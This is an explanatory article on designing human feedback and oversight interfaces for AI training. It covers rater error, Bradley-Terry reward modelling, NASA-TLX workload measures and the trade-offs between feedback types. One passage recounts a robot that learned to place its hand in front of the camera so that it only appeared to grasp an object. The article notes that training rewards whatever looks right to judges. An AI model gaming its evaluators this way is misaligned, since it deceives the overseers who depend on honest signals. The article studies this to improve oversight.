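# Interfaces for human feedback and oversight of AI: question design, cognitive load and uncertainty cues

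## What a feedback interface does and where human error enters

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method of training an AI system on people's judgements of its behaviour. Developers use it when they can recognise good behaviour but can't write it down as a formula, as is usually the case with a helpful answer or a tidy kitchen. People also judge AI systems after training, when they check the facts in a finished answer or watch a system carry out a task. In each case, the feedback interface is the screen, device or procedure through which the person sees the behaviour and responds to it. Its design affects what people notice and what they answer. Researchers have studied this effect rather little, and Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, calls building such interfaces "more of an art than a science".

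A supervisor is anyone who acts as a teacher, rater or overseer of an AI system. A teacher trains a learner by demonstration, correction or reward. In *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024) give the example of a household robot that arrives with general skills but still has to learn where its new owners keep things. An owner who shows it the right cupboard for the cups is a teacher. A rater, often called an "annotator" or "labeller" in the literature, judges finished outputs, for instance by reading two chatbot answers to the same question and picking the better one. An overseer reviews or interrupts a system that is acting. For example, an office worker might watch a software agent fill in a payment form, read the agent trace (the record of its plans, actions and screenshots) and decide whether the payment may go out.

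An overseer's mistake, such as letting a payment go to the wrong account, can do more harm than a rater's mistake, which affects one label among thousands.

### One judgement, from screen to model

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) set the pattern that most later work follows. The software cut clips of one to two seconds from the behaviour of simulated robots and agents playing Atari games, then showed them in pairs to contractors, who judged each pair in three to five seconds on average. These judgements trained a reward model, a neural network that predicts which behaviour people prefer. The agent then practised against the predicted reward, and people gave feedback on less than 1% of what it did. DeepMind (2017) reports that about 900 judgements taught a simulated robot to do a backflip. Because the reward model generalises from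 these judgements to behaviour that nobody watched, it also carries over their mistakes.

People can't review everything, so a feedback interface has to select what to show them. Christiano and colleagues trained several reward models and sent people the pairs on which the models' predictions differed most. They called this method a crude approximation, and in their tests it made the results worse on some tasks. Selection can cause errors of omission, because people can't label a fault they never see. Omissions can also arise later. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a system trained against a reward model may produce outputs unlike any that the raters saw. Similarly, an overseer reading a log can miss the one action that mattered if the log leaves it out.

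Metz and colleagues describe a tension in displaying a machine's behaviour to people, since a faithful record can be too much to take in and a digestible one leaves things out. The standard example of a display error comes from OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences*, in which a robot that was supposed to grasp an object instead put its hand between the object and the camera, so it only appeared to be holding the object. A flat video carries little information about depth, so a more careful evaluator might have done no better with the same video. OpenAI fixed this by drawing thick white lines into the scene, which helped people judge distance. Kaufmann, Ball and colleagues add in *On the Challenges and Practices of Reinforcement Learning from Real Human Feedback* that training can make such errors worse, because an agent earns reward for whatever looks right to the people judging it.

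The next step is **interpretation**, in which the person works out what happened and what the question means. Misunderstanding and fatigue can cause errors here, and so can appearances. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* lists the tendency to find longer answers more helpful and to prefer a fluent wrong answer. Even someone who sees everything correctly may answer a different question from the intended one. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) used a small driving game in which each move costs a point, a coin earns one and the goal earns fifty. One clip can have a higher score while another shows better driving decisions, so a rater could reasonably call either one "better", depending on whether they judge the total or the decisions.

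In these experiments, the researchers kept the scoring rule fixed and changed the information on screen, the raters' training or the wording of the question. Each change shifted answers towards at least one intended reading, although changing the wording alone worked only in some settings. A rater's answer therefore depends partly on how it was collected.

A sound opinion can still become a wrong label when people record it. They press the wrong key, favour whichever option came first, or give the same answer all the way down to finish sooner (straightlining). Showing people their choice and asking them to confirm it may not catch these errors. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) tested something similar. Fifty people compared pairs of AI responses, then justified each choice on a page that displayed the response they had chosen. On four trials per person, the page displayed the rejected response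 instead. Participants missed 91% of the 200 swaps, and some praised details that appeared only in the rejected response. This is a single preprint with a small sample. The page also had no A/B labels or side-by-side view, so the result is stronger evidence against weak confirmation screens than against well-designed ones.

An overseer's response stops an action or lets it continue, and the typical error is responding too late, since some actions can't be undone. A teacher's or rater's response becomes training data. Learning from that data requires an assumption about how people's answers relate to what they value, and if the assumption is wrong, the software will misinterpret even honest answers.

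### How preferences become rewards

The usual assumption is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives every output a hidden score, its reward, and turns the difference between two rewards into a probability of preference:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Here r_A and r_B are the rewards of outputs A and B. Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 2 gives 88%. Only the gap matters, so adding the same amount to both rewards changes nothing. Christiano and colleagues compare this to the Elo system in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts who will win. Training adjusts the reward model until the predicted probabilities fit people's choices. For a single pair with preference probability *p*, the fitted gap is the natural logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*).

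Suppose that 80 of 100 raters truly prefer A to B. The gap between A and B is then ln(80/20), or 1.39. If 20% of the answers flip at random because raters misclick or lose attention, 16 of the 80 votes for A go to B, and 4 of the 20 votes for B go to A. A then has 68 votes to B's 32, and the fitted gap falls to ln(68/32), or 0.75. The errors shrink the gap by nearly half but leave A ahead.

More labels help with this kind of error. A single noisy rater picks A 68% of the time, whereas the majority of 25 independent raters picks A about 97% of the time, and with a few hundred the order is almost certain. Extra labels won't bring the count back from 68 to 80, however. That requires an estimate of how often people slip. Christiano and colleagues built one into their reward model by assuming a 10% chance that the person had answered at random.

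Shared misjudgements can reverse a preference, whereas random slips only weaken it. If a bad camera angle leads two in five raters to pick B regardless of what they would otherwise have chosen, A's 80 votes drop to 48, the fitted gap becomes −0.08, and the reward model ranks the worse output first. Collecting ten times as many labels through the same camera only makes that wrong ranking more certain. Correcting it requires changing what raters see or how they work.

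Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, consider a case where stressful working conditions push raters' preferences in a common direction. If a fifth of the labels come from affected raters, whose preferences shift by 15 percentage points, an even split becomes 53 to 47 and the reward gap moves by 0.12. This small shift can recur across a whole class of prompts, and further training magnifies it. The odds of the favoured kind of answer rise by a factor of e^(0.12/λ), where λ is the strength of the penalty that keeps the trained system close to its starting point. With λ at 0.1, the factor is 3.3.

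The paper also shows why a large workforce can provide much less information than its size suggests. If 1,000 raters work in groups of 200 and the correlation within each group is 0.1, they provide about as much information as 48 independent raters. These figures illustrate a hypothesis. Nobody has directly measured that correlation among RLHF raters, and the evidence of psychological strain comes mostly from content moderation.

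Not every error that raters share does harm. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) reports experiments on graded preference labels in which a systematic shift barely affected the reward model's benchmark scores, while random corruption lowered them gradually. If a lenient rater scores every output one point too high, the differences between outputs stay the same, and the Bradley-Terry model uses only those differences. The dangerous errors are those that favour a particular kind of output, such as long answers or a robot hand placed in front of the camera so that it only appears to grasp an object.

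Which labels are wrong also matters. In a separate experiment, Wu deliberately flipped labels in a public preference dataset and retrained reward models on it. Random flips halved the average reward gap once they reached about 16% of labels for a small model and 33% for a larger one. But flipping 10% lowered the small model's accuracy at picking the preferred response by less than one percentage point, so the usual accuracy check would probably have missed the damage. Flips confined to the 30% of pairs closest in reward nearly destroyed the signal, while the same number of flips among the clearest pairs left it largely intact.

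Real mistakes are probably also more common on close pairs. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) reports that complex or ambiguous prompts typically draw more disagreement, and it estimates the share of noisy labels in public human-labelled datasets at 3.58% to 47.77%. The top figure is hard to interpret as a rate of accidental errors, because random flips at that rate would turn an 80% preference into 51%, leaving almost nothing to learn. Some of the labels counted as noise may reflect honest disagreement, as when one reader wants detail and another finds it tedious. Kaufmann and colleagues cite a language study whose authors agreed with one another on only 60% of a sample of labels.

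### Load, cues and reliance

Cognitive load is the demand a task places on a person's limited attention and working memory (the small amount of information they can hold in mind at once). Comparing two long answers means remembering the first while reading the second, so the load is higher than for two one-line answers. People can respond to high load by slowing down or trying harder, at least for a while, so it doesn't always lead to more mistakes. This is one reason researchers measure workload separately from mistakes, using questionnaires or physical signals.

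An uncertainty cue is any signal that shows a supervisor how unsure the AI is. It might be a percentage, a highlighted phrase, a tone or a vibration. If the cue is an alert, someone has to choose the level of uncertainty that triggers it. A cue's value depends on calibration, which is how closely the AI's stated confidence matches how often it is right. When a well-calibrated system marks answers as 80% certain, about four in five of them are correct.

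Over-reliance means accepting the AI's answer when it is wrong and the person would have done better alone. For example, a fact-checker over-relies if they accept the AI's wrong date when they would have found the right one in a minute. Under-reliance means rejecting or ignoring an answer that is right. A badly calibrated confidence cue can produce either mistake. If the stated confidence is too high, it can lead people to accept errors. If it is too low, they may spend their time rechecking good work or stop looking at the cue.

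An interface can change accuracy, speed, workload and confidence independently, so a gain in one is poor evidence of a gain in another. Christiano and colleagues found that people compared short clips nearly as fast as single frames, yet the agent learned significantly more from the answers about clips. Kaufmann and colleagues describe a study in which a slider was slightly harder to use than a short list of options but produced better learning. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues could train raters to follow a chosen reading of "better", but when raters had to apply the training to a new domain in a follow-up experiment, it failed for one of the readings, possibly because the combined task tired them. In Wu's experiment, people justified the swapped choices at about the same length and speed as their real ones, so a manager could not have used their pace to identify which labels to distrust.

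## How cognitive load is measured and weighed against accuracy

Nobody can observe cognitive load directly, so researchers infer it from what people report, how well they perform a second task, how they behave and how their bodies respond. These measures also change for reasons unrelated to load. A rater's pulse may rise because a comparison is hard or because they have just had coffee.

Definitions of mental workload vary too. *Should we use the NASA-TLX in HCI?* (Babaei, Dingler and colleagues, 2025), a critique of workload measurement in human-computer interaction (HCI), cites a review that counted 68. Some describe the demands of the task and others the effort a person makes. Two long answers place the same demands on a careful rater and a careless one, but only the careful rater makes the effort. Most measures pick up effort, so a low reading can mean that the task was easy or that the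 person made little effort.

### Questionnaires and the NASA-TLX

The most common questionnaire is the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), which researchers at NASA developed in the 1980s, mainly for aviation. In *Development of NASA-TLX (Task Load Index)*, Hart and Staveland started with ratings of ten workload-related factors from 16 experiments. The finished questionnaire has six scales, each from 0 to 100. Five run from low to high, but the performance scale runs from good to poor, so a high score there means the person thinks they did badly.

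In the original procedure, the person also sees all 15 possible pairs of scales and picks the one in each pair that contributed more to their workload. The number of times they pick a scale, from 0 to 5, becomes its weight. NASA's manual gives the scoring rule: multiply each rating by its weight, add up the results and divide by 15. Here is how that works for a rater who has spent an hour comparing long chatbot answers:

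| Scale | Rating | Weight | Rating × weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | 80 | 5 | 400 |
| Physical demand | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Temporal demand (time pressure) | 60 | 4 | 240 |
| Performance | 40 | 3 | 120 |
| Effort | 70 | 2 | 140 |
| Frustration | 50 | 1 | 50 |
| Total | 310 | 15 | 950 |

The weighted score is 950/15, or 63.3. Many researchers skip the weights and average the six ratings, which gives 310/6, or 51.7. They call this version the raw TLX.

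The same hour of work therefore gets two scores nearly 12 points apart. If one study reports 63 for its interface and another reports 52, the whole difference could come from the scoring method. No fixed correction can convert raw scores into weighted ones, because the gap depends on which scales each person considers important. If this rater had ranked the scales in the opposite order, the weighted score would have been 40, well below the raw score.

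Much of the gap in this example comes from physical demand, which hardly matters when someone is reading at a desk. Leaving that scale out would raise the plain average from 51.7 to 60. A teacher who pushes a robot arm through a movement might rate physical demand much higher, so raw scores can make screen work seem less demanding than hands-on teaching.

Researchers often don't say which version they used. Babaei and colleagues examined 75 papers from CHI, a leading conference on human-computer interaction, and found that 14 stated they had used the raw version and two the weighted one. Fourteen papers described altered scales, some with seven or ten points. The medium can also matter. In an earlier experiment they cite, people reported higher workload on a computer than on paper for the same task.

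Researchers still disagree about whether the weights are worth the trouble. Hart (2006), in *NASA-Task Load Index (NASA-TLX); 20 Years Later*, reviewed 550 studies, of which 29 compared the raw and weighted versions. The raw version was more sensitive in some, less sensitive in others and equally sensitive in the rest. Babaei and colleagues consider the weights redundant. *Investigating the Task Load* (2025) compared three versions in an online study and defends the full procedure as giving more insight without overburdening participants. Either version can work for comparing two interfaces within one study if everyone uses the same one.

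A workload score of 80 doesn't mean a third more load than 60, because the steps on the scale aren't equal. People also judge a task against whatever else they have just done, and may use only part of the scale. Hart thought researchers were a long way from finding a "redline", a score above which workload is too high in any job.

The questionnaire's reliability has had less attention than its popularity would suggest. According to HRI Scale Database's *NASA Task Load Index (TLX)* (2025), the original publication reported a test of validity (whether the scale measures what it should) but no measure of reliability. Babaei and colleagues later found acceptable internal consistency of 0.74, where researchers usually look for at least 0.7. This means the six ratings tend to rise and fall together, but it doesn't establish that they measure load.

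A single score at the end also doesn't show how load changed during the session. An overseer might spend 50 quiet minutes watching an agent and 10 frantic minutes stopping a bad payment, then give the same rating as someone who was moderately busy throughout. Researchers can ask for a rating after each segment or, if that would interrupt the work, collect the ratings afterwards while playing back a recording. NASA's manual reports that ratings collected with a recording correlated highly with immediate ones in two simulations.

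### Secondary tasks, behaviour and physiology

A secondary task measures how much attention the main task leaves free. For example, an overseer might read an agent trace while pressing a key whenever a tone sounds. Researchers record how quickly the person responds and how many tones they miss, then compare both with their results on the tone task alone. If someone normally responds in 400 milliseconds but takes 550 with one trace viewer and 700 with another, the second viewer probably leaves them less spare attention.

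People can protect their score on the tones by neglecting the trace, so researchers also need to record accuracy on the main task. The choice of secondary task also affects the result. Under multiple resource theory, which Babaei and colleagues describe, two tasks interfere more when they draw on the same mental resource, such as vision. A flashing light may therefore interfere more with reading than a tone would, even if the trace is equally hard. The extra task also adds load of its own, so it suits laboratory tests better than live oversight.

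Behavioural measures come from logs of ordinary work. The software records how long each judgement takes, where the rater pauses and whether they give the same answer when an item is repeated. Researchers then look for departures from that rater's usual pattern on similar items. Logs are inexpensive and don't interrupt the rater, but they are hard to interpret. A judgement may take longer because the text is long or the rater is being careful, and a pause may mean the rater is thinking or has turned to something else. A very fast answer may mean the item was easy or the rater has stopped reading.

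Repeating items can help detect a drop in a rater's accuracy, up to a point. If a rater answers yes/no questions with 85% accuracy and makes errors at random, they will give the same answer twice on about 75% of repeats, because they can be right both times (0.85²) or wrong both times (0.15²). If tiredness lowers their accuracy to 75%, they will give the same answer on about 63%. But with only 20 repeats, each estimate has a standard error of roughly ten percentage points, so a drop of that size could easily be chance. Consistency also doesn't reveal errors that repeat, since a rater who always picks the longer answer would be perfectly consistent.

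Physiological measures record the body's response to mental effort. Pupils tend to widen when people think hard, and an eye tracker can measure this. Electroencephalography (EEG) uses electrodes on the scalp to record electrical activity in the brain. Slow theta waves towards the front of the head often grow stronger as mental demand increases, while alpha waves often weaken. Heart rate tends to rise with effort, and the intervals between beats tend to become more even.

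None of these signals measures load directly. To estimate load from them, researchers typically record each person at rest and during easy and hard versions of a known task, then fit a model to distinguish the conditions. The estimate depends on the task used for calibration, so a model fitted to people remembering digits may do poorly when they are checking a citation.

Factors other than cognitive load can strongly affect physiological measures. A brighter screen shrinks the pupils, blinks and jaw movements disturb the EEG, and standing up or feeling anxious raises the heart rate. These measures are attractive because they run continuously without asking the person to do anything, but only 6% of the studies in Hart's review included them.

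### When the measures disagree

If all these methods measured the same thing, their results should change together when a task gets harder. Babaei and colleagues tested this with two questionnaires and a record of performance. They had 98 people type sentences online using only the space bar. The software highlighted groups of letters in turn, and people pressed the bar when the group they wanted lit up. Each highlight lasted one second for one set of participants and half a second for the other.

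The software went through about 11.8 highlights per character at the faster setting and 5.6 at the slower one, which the researchers took as confirmation that the faster setting was harder. But raw NASA-TLX scores averaged 48 at the faster setting and 52 at the slower one, a difference that could be due to chance. A second questionnaire, which covers 17 kinds of mental and physical activity, showed no clear difference either. The correlation between the two questionnaires was only 0.23, and between NASA-TLX scores and typing speed it was −0.23.

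Two details of the study weaken this evidence against the questionnaires. Highlights lasted half as long in the hard version, so typing a character took about 5.9 seconds, compared with 5.6 in the easy version, and the two groups may have felt about equally busy. Each participant also tried only one version, so nobody could rate one against the other. A designer comparing two feedback interfaces would do better to have the same people use both, with half starting on each.

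Cau and Spano (2025) point out in *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* that studies of AI-assisted decisions rarely measure cognitive load. In their experiment, 288 people each decided whether to approve eight loan applications, most of them with advice from an AI, and rated the difficulty of each decision from 1 to 7.

People found the decisions easier when the AI's confidence was high, and their odds of agreeing with it were about 3.4 times as high as when its confidence was low. Yet the AI was right on two of the four high-confidence applications, compared with three of the four low-confidence ones. People therefore reported lower load on the applications where the AI's advice most needed checking.

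People's own accuracy was nevertheless higher on the high-confidence cases, perhaps because these were different loan applications and some were easier for a person to judge. The experiment can't separate that from the effect of the confidence figure, so it doesn't show that a high figure makes people careless.

Two kinds of self-report also gave different results in this study, and asking only about the difficulty of decisions would have missed a problem with one type of explanation. One group saw counterfactual explanations, which show how an application would have to change for the AI to decide differently. People reported less difficulty making a decision with these explanations when the AI was right, but at the end they rated them as harder to understand than a chart of the factors behind the AI's decision.

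Workload can also stay level while another measure improves. In *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring* (Wang, Xing and colleagues, 2026), vibration cues raised people's ratings of their own awareness but not their NASA-TLX workload scores.

### Why less load isn't always better

Suppose the rater from the worked example gets bored, stops reading the second answer in each pair and picks whichever looks neater. They might rate mental demand at 30, physical demand and frustration at 10, time pressure at 20, performance at 10 and effort at 15. With the same weights, their NASA-TLX score drops from 63.3 to 20. The performance scale lowers the score further because someone who doesn't notice their mistakes will report that they are doing well.

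A high workload score can also be misleading, because it may come from someone who is keeping their accuracy up through extra effort. Babaei and colleagues point out that people may also report more workload because they know they are doing badly. A correlation between high workload and errors therefore doesn't show which caused the other.

Workload is especially hard to judge from the outside when a task involves little activity. Hart notes that watching for rare events can produce extremely high workload, partly through boredom. Babaei and colleagues cite two groups who only had to wait and averaged just 12.0 and 14.8 on the NASA-TLX. An overseer watching a reliable agent may have a high workload if they are still looking for mistakes, or a low one if they have stopped.

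One way to tell why effort has fallen is to plant a few known errors in the work. If people still catch the errors, the interface has probably made checking easier. If they catch fewer, they have probably stopped checking.

### What a slower, more accurate label is worth

When an interface slows people down but makes them more accurate, designers need a way to compare the gain with the cost. Information theory offers one for simple labels. A bit is the amount of information that settles a fifty-fifty question. Suppose that "yes" and "no" are equally common and that raters are equally likely to err in either direction. A label with accuracy *p* then carries this many bits:

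$$I(p) = 1 + p\log_2 p + (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

A perfect binary label carries one bit of information, and a random one carries none. Raising accuracy from 75% to 85% roughly doubles the information per label, from about 0.19 bits to about 0.39.

With one interface, a rater might produce 30 labels an hour at 75% accuracy, which gives about 5.7 bits of information. With another, the same rater might produce 20 an hour at 85%, which gives about 7.8 bits. The slower interface gives more information even though the faster one produces more correct labels (22.5 an hour against 17), because nobody knows which labels are correct.

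With the fast interface, a team would need to take the majority of three independent labels per item to reach about 84% accuracy, so 30 labels would cover only 10 items. The slow interface covers 20 items at 85% with one label each. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the slow interface's lead, because majority voting discards information by treating a split vote like a unanimous one.

Workload matters here because users may become less accurate as they tire. If the slower interface is tiring and accuracy falls from 85% to 80%, its output drops to 5.6 bits an hour and it loses its advantage. At 78%, output is only 4.8 bits an hour. A ten-minute trial would be too short to show this decline, so designers should measure accuracy over a realistic shift and treat a high workload rating as a warning that early results may not last.

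The calculation also assumes independent errors, so it overstates the value of labels that share a mistake. It doesn't suit most overseers either, since letting a wrong payment through usually does far more harm than pausing a correct one. For them, designers need to count the harm from each kind of error and the time spent checking.

### Interfaces that adapt to load

Software that could detect when a supervisor was overloaded could hold back minor alerts, split a long agent trace into parts or suggest a break. It would have to collect a signal such as heart rate, compare it with the person's baseline, estimate their load and decide whether to change anything. It would also have to assess how reliable its estimate is, because a raised heart rate is better evidence when the baseline comes from months of recordings than when it comes from a single day.

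Moghaddam and Alipour (2026), in *Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration*, reviewed 50 works and found that only ten modelled uncertainty about the human side at all. Most of those ten relied on broad traits, self-reports or how often people followed the AI, rather than on live signals from several sensors. Of the 50 works, nine learned from data when or how to intervene, six used fixed rules or thresholds, and the rest built in a single intervention from the start.

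These counts cover more than cognitive load, since uncertainty about the human includes doubts about a person's skill or reliance on the AI. The reviewers also chose works to cover the range of methods rather than to find every study, so ten in 50 isn't an estimate for the whole field. More importantly, they found that researchers tend to study sensing and intervention separately. Researchers usually judge a sensor by how accurately it estimates a person's state, and seldom by whether acting on that estimate helps.

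Moghaddam and Alipour illustrate an integrated system with an imagined factory aisle shared by people and robots. A wearable device suggests that an operator in their second week is under high load, but the system treats this reading cautiously because it has little history for them. The robot explains its next move to the newcomer and says nothing to an experienced colleague. Robots keep their distance from people according to a fixed rule that an auditor can read, while the system learns when to explain or ask a question. Nobody has tested this system.

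Adapting an interface to cognitive load can change the signal used to measure that load. Suppose a system simplifies the screen when an overseer's pupils widen. If the simpler screen is also darker, their pupils widen further, and the system may simplify it again. Separate thresholds for switching the simpler view on and off would prevent flickering but not this error. To correct the error, the software has to account for screen brightness or use a second measure that doesn't depend on light.

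Deciding how to respond to a low reading is harder. In the factory example, an operator who no longer glances at approaching robots may have learned their habits or may have become complacent, and the two look alike until a robot does something unusual. The right response to complacency is to ask more of the operator, but a system designed only to reduce load would do the opposite.

To test whether adaptation helps, researchers could compare three groups. The first would use an interface that responds to measured load, the second would get the same changes at times unrelated to load, and the third would use the simpler screen throughout. If all three groups catch the same number of planted errors, the sensors don't improve accuracy, and a well-designed fixed screen would be cheaper and more private.

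## What the person is asked to give: demonstrations, ratings, comparisons or corrections

A person teaching a robot to stack plates safely can show it how, give its attempt a thumbs-up, choose the better of two attempts or point out where one went wrong. These answers differ in how much information they carry and how much effort they take. Koppol, Admoni and Simmons (2021), in *Interaction Considerations in Learning from Humans*, sort them into four types. Showing means demonstrating the task. Categorizing means giving one example a label or a reward. Sorting means ranking two or more examples, or a whole group on one screen, as in *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). Evaluating means working inside a single example, by correcting some of its steps or marking the good ones. The term "evaluating" is easy to misread, because many researchers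 use "evaluative feedback" for ratings, which count as categorizing here.

Four features define the types. Query size is the number of the learner's actions that the person sees, and response size is the number of actions they give back. Intervention options count the ways of choosing which steps to respond to. The response choice space is the number of possible answers. For a task with ten steps and four possible actions at each step, the features look like this:

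| Type | Example | Query size | Response size | Intervention options | Possible answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Showing | Demonstrate the task | 0 | 10 | 0 | 1,048,576 |
| Categorizing | Thumbs up or down | 10 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Sorting | Pick the better of two attempts | 20 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Evaluating | Mark the good steps | 10 | 0 to 10 | 1,024 | 1,024 |

The number of possible answers limits how much information one answer can carry. A thumbs-up or a choice between two attempts carries at most one bit, a ranking of four attempts about 4.6 bits (24 possible orders), marking steps 10 bits, and a demonstration 20 bits (about a million possibilities). Real answers carry less, because people make mistakes and most of the possible demonstrations would make no sense.

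*Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) proves that comparisons can narrow down a person's goal further than demonstrations or corrections can, because comparisons can rank attempts that start from different situations. But the proof concerns what comparisons across all possible attempts would reveal. One good demonstration ranks an attempt above every alternative from the same starting point, while one comparison ranks it above only one other attempt. The better choice therefore depends on how many answers of each type people can give, and how well they give them.

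### What each type costs people

Koppol and colleagues expected cognitive load to rise with the size of the response and the number of possible answers, which would make demonstrations the hardest. They recruited 150 online workers and analysed the 144 who completed the study properly. Half worked on a lunar lander game and half on image captions. Everyone tried all four types of feedback on their task, in varying orders, and answered five questions with each.

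In the game, participants flew the lander with the keyboard, rated a video of a flight with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, chose the better of two videos, or used a slider to select the best part of a video. In the caption task, they typed a one-word caption, rated a caption with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, chose between two captions, or selected the parts of the image that best justified a caption.

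As a secondary task, participants pressed a key whenever a circle on the screen turned pink. They rated their confidence after each answer. After finishing each type, they rated their mental effort on a nine-point scale and answered a few usability questions, including the frustration question from the NASA-TLX.

Evaluating got the worst self-reports on nearly every measure. In both tasks, people found it more effortful, frustrating and needlessly complex than any other type of feedback, and it took them longest. Comparing two flights took longer than flying the lander or giving a thumbs-up, and people rated it as more effort than a thumbs-up. They were also less confident in their comparisons than in their flying or their thumbs-up responses. Demonstrations were therefore among the easiest types, despite having by far the most possible answers. Koppol and colleagues suggest this is because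 people take shortcuts, as when someone captioning a photo of a library doesn't consider every word they know.

The reaction times gave different results. In the caption task, people reacted to the pink circle fastest while evaluating, which would normally mean that evaluating was the least demanding type. The researchers think the longer answers may have given people more chances to respond to the circle. In the game, people reacted significantly more slowly while flying than while making thumbs-up judgements, but some of that delay may have occurred because flying and reacting both used the keyboard.

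Participants didn't always prefer the easier method either. In the game, they liked flying best, followed by comparisons, thumbs and evaluating, even though they had rated comparisons as harder than thumbs. In the caption task, the order was thumbs, comparisons, typing a caption and evaluating.

These results are weaker evidence against evaluating than they appear. The study tested only one form of evaluation, which asked people to find the best part of a flight, an odd request when the flight ends in a crash. Correcting a wrong action may feel more natural. More importantly, the researchers didn't score the answers or train a model on them, and people who felt confident flying the lander may still have landed it badly.

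### Checking AI-written descriptions for half an hour

Five answers per type are also too few to show what happens when people get tired or bored. Shahriari, Hashky and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison of Text-Based Inputs for Human-in-the-Loop Feedback in Vision–Language Models*, gave raters 30 minutes to review up to 100 short video clips, each with an AI-written description. Half the descriptions were correct, 25% contained one error, 15% contained two and 10% were completely wrong.

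Each rater used one of four methods throughout: answering yes or no, selecting the wrong words, replacing the wrong words, or writing free text. The researchers recruited 149 people with a median age of 20, offered them extra credit, and dropped 13 whose average quality score was below 60%. The score was the share of a description's parts, such as the person, action, object and place, that the rater handled correctly. Yes/no answers scored either 0 or 1.

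Yes/no answers were the fastest, followed by selecting words. Replacing words and writing free text took longest, with no clear difference between them over the whole session. Raters sped up with every method, mostly between the first 25 clips and the next 25. In the last 25, raters kept getting faster at writing free text, which became quicker than replacing words.

Free text had the highest quality score overall, but in the last 25 clips it fell below both methods that work on individual words, which held steadier. Shahriari and colleagues think that writing a sentence every time tired people. The time limit may also have contributed. If it kept slow writers from reaching the last 25 clips, the score there came from faster and perhaps less careful writers. Comparing only raters who finished all 100 clips would help separate these explanations.

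The scores are less useful for comparing methods. Suppose a description has four parts and one is wrong. A rater who misses the error scores 0 with the yes/no method but 0.75 with any of the others, because they correctly left three parts alone. Raters using free text or word replacement can also score above 1 by adding accurate details. Some of free text's lead therefore comes from the scoring rule. This doesn't affect comparisons over time within one method.

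The researchers then used the feedback to fine-tune two vision-language models, which take video and text as input. The models had to judge whether a description matched its clip:

| Feedback | LLaVA-NeXT-Video | Video-LLaVA |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 40% |
| Yes/no | 80% | 65% |
| Selected words | 80% | 57% |
| Replaced words | 84% | 68% |
| Free text | 90% | 75% |

Yes/no feedback did well for the little effort it takes, and free text did best. But the test used only ten clips, and the prompt included the rater's feedback on the same description, so a model could get the right answer by repeating the rater's verdict. These figures mostly show how well the models used feedback they were given, and are poor evidence of how well the models would check new descriptions without it.

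Shahriari and colleagues also tried to get the benefits of free text without asking people to write it, by having a language model, Llama 3, turn the simpler answers into sentences. For Video-LLaVA, this raised accuracy from 68% to 82% when the answers were replaced words, but lowered it from 65% to 26% when they were yes or no. A "no" doesn't specify what was wrong, so the sentence Llama 3 wrote from it was a guess.

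The researchers suggest using free text for early exploration and word replacement for longer sessions. That seems sensible, though they didn't test switching between them. Raters who switch would have to learn a second method, which might erase some of the early speed gains.

### RLHF-Blender and the comparison of feedback types

These two studies are hard to combine because they used different tasks, interfaces and measures. Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2023) built *RLHF-Blender*, a shared tool for this kind of research. Its interface has a slider for ratings, drag-and-drop ranking, controls for correcting an action or demonstrating a task, and a brush for highlighting the important parts of an image. Researchers can turn each of these on or off. The software logs what people do, converts their answers to a common format and uses them to train reward models.

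One intended use of RLHF-Blender is to estimate how reliable people are with each type of feedback. Researchers often represent reliability with a number, β, that multiplies the reward gap between two options in the Bradley-Terry model. With a gap of 1, raising β from 1 to 3 raises the chance of picking the better option from 73% to 95%. Many researchers assume a value for β, but RLHF-Blender proposes measuring it and letting it vary with the type of feedback, the task and the stage of training.

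Researchers can measure β, a person's rationality level, only if they already know the person's goal. In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022), participants were shown how many points each colour of tile was worth, and they gave 25 demonstrations followed by 25 comparisons. The demonstrations always came first and were done under time pressure, so a difference in reliability between the two types of feedback could partly reflect haste or lack of practice.

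RLHF-Blender's developers hadn't yet tested it in a large user study when they published it. The same group's follow-up, *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl and colleagues, 2025), used software instead of people to simulate ratings, comparisons, demonstrations, corrections and two kinds of description. One kind of description scores a group of similar situations, and the other compares two such groups. The researchers generated this feedback for ten environments, including walking robots and driving games, then trained reward models on each type and used them to train agents.

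Descriptions generally worked best, although demonstrations worked best for a simulated swimmer. Other types of feedback matched or beat comparisons in several environments. When the researchers added errors, the reward models trained on descriptions were less affected than those trained on ratings or comparisons. Averaging the reward models from all six types worked as well as the best single type for one simulated robot but helped little for another.

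These results are evidence against the common assumption that comparisons are the best source of training data, but they don't account for the person's effort. The researchers used 10,000 segments or groups for each type of feedback, and a person would need far longer to demonstrate 10,000 segments than to rate them. The robustness of descriptions also depends on how realistic the simulated errors are. The software calculated each score from the true rewards and then added noise, whereas a person would have to understand what the situations in a group had in common. On the project's website, Metz and colleagues describe using real human feedback as a next step.

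### How a system chooses its questions

After a designer chooses comparisons, the system still has to select which two options to show. A robot that asks for help during a task also has to decide whether to interrupt. The system can ask the question it is most uncertain about, but the person may find that question difficult too.

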